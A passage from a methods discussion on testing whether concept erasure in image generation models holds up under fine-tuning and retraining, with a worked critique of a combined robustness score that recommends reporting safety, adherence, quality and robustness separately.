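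For fine-tuning, the tester should count unsafe images at regular intervals, because the content can return early in training. The original model should go through the same fine-tuning as a control. Deliberate retraining is harder to interpret, because anyone with the weights and enough pictures can eventually train a model to produce almost anything. The tester could compare how long the erased content takes to return with how long the model takes to learn something equally complex that it was never trained on. If the erased content returns much faster, the model had probably kept some of it.

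Attack results also need a measure of preservation beside them, preferably at several strengths of erasure. Combining everything into one score can hide what went wrong. Alam and colleagues average safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness with a harmonic mean, where robustness is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

and $\Delta h$ is the rise in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning. With that score in percentage points, as their safety formula implies, a model with no rise gets 0.5 for robustness, a rise of one point gives 0.27, and a rise of five gives 0.007. If the other three scores are all 0.9, the combined score falls from 0.75 to 0.57 and then to 0.03. A model whose unsafe output rises from 2% to 7% would therefore score almost as badly as one whose erasure failed completely, so the four scores are more informative when reported separately.
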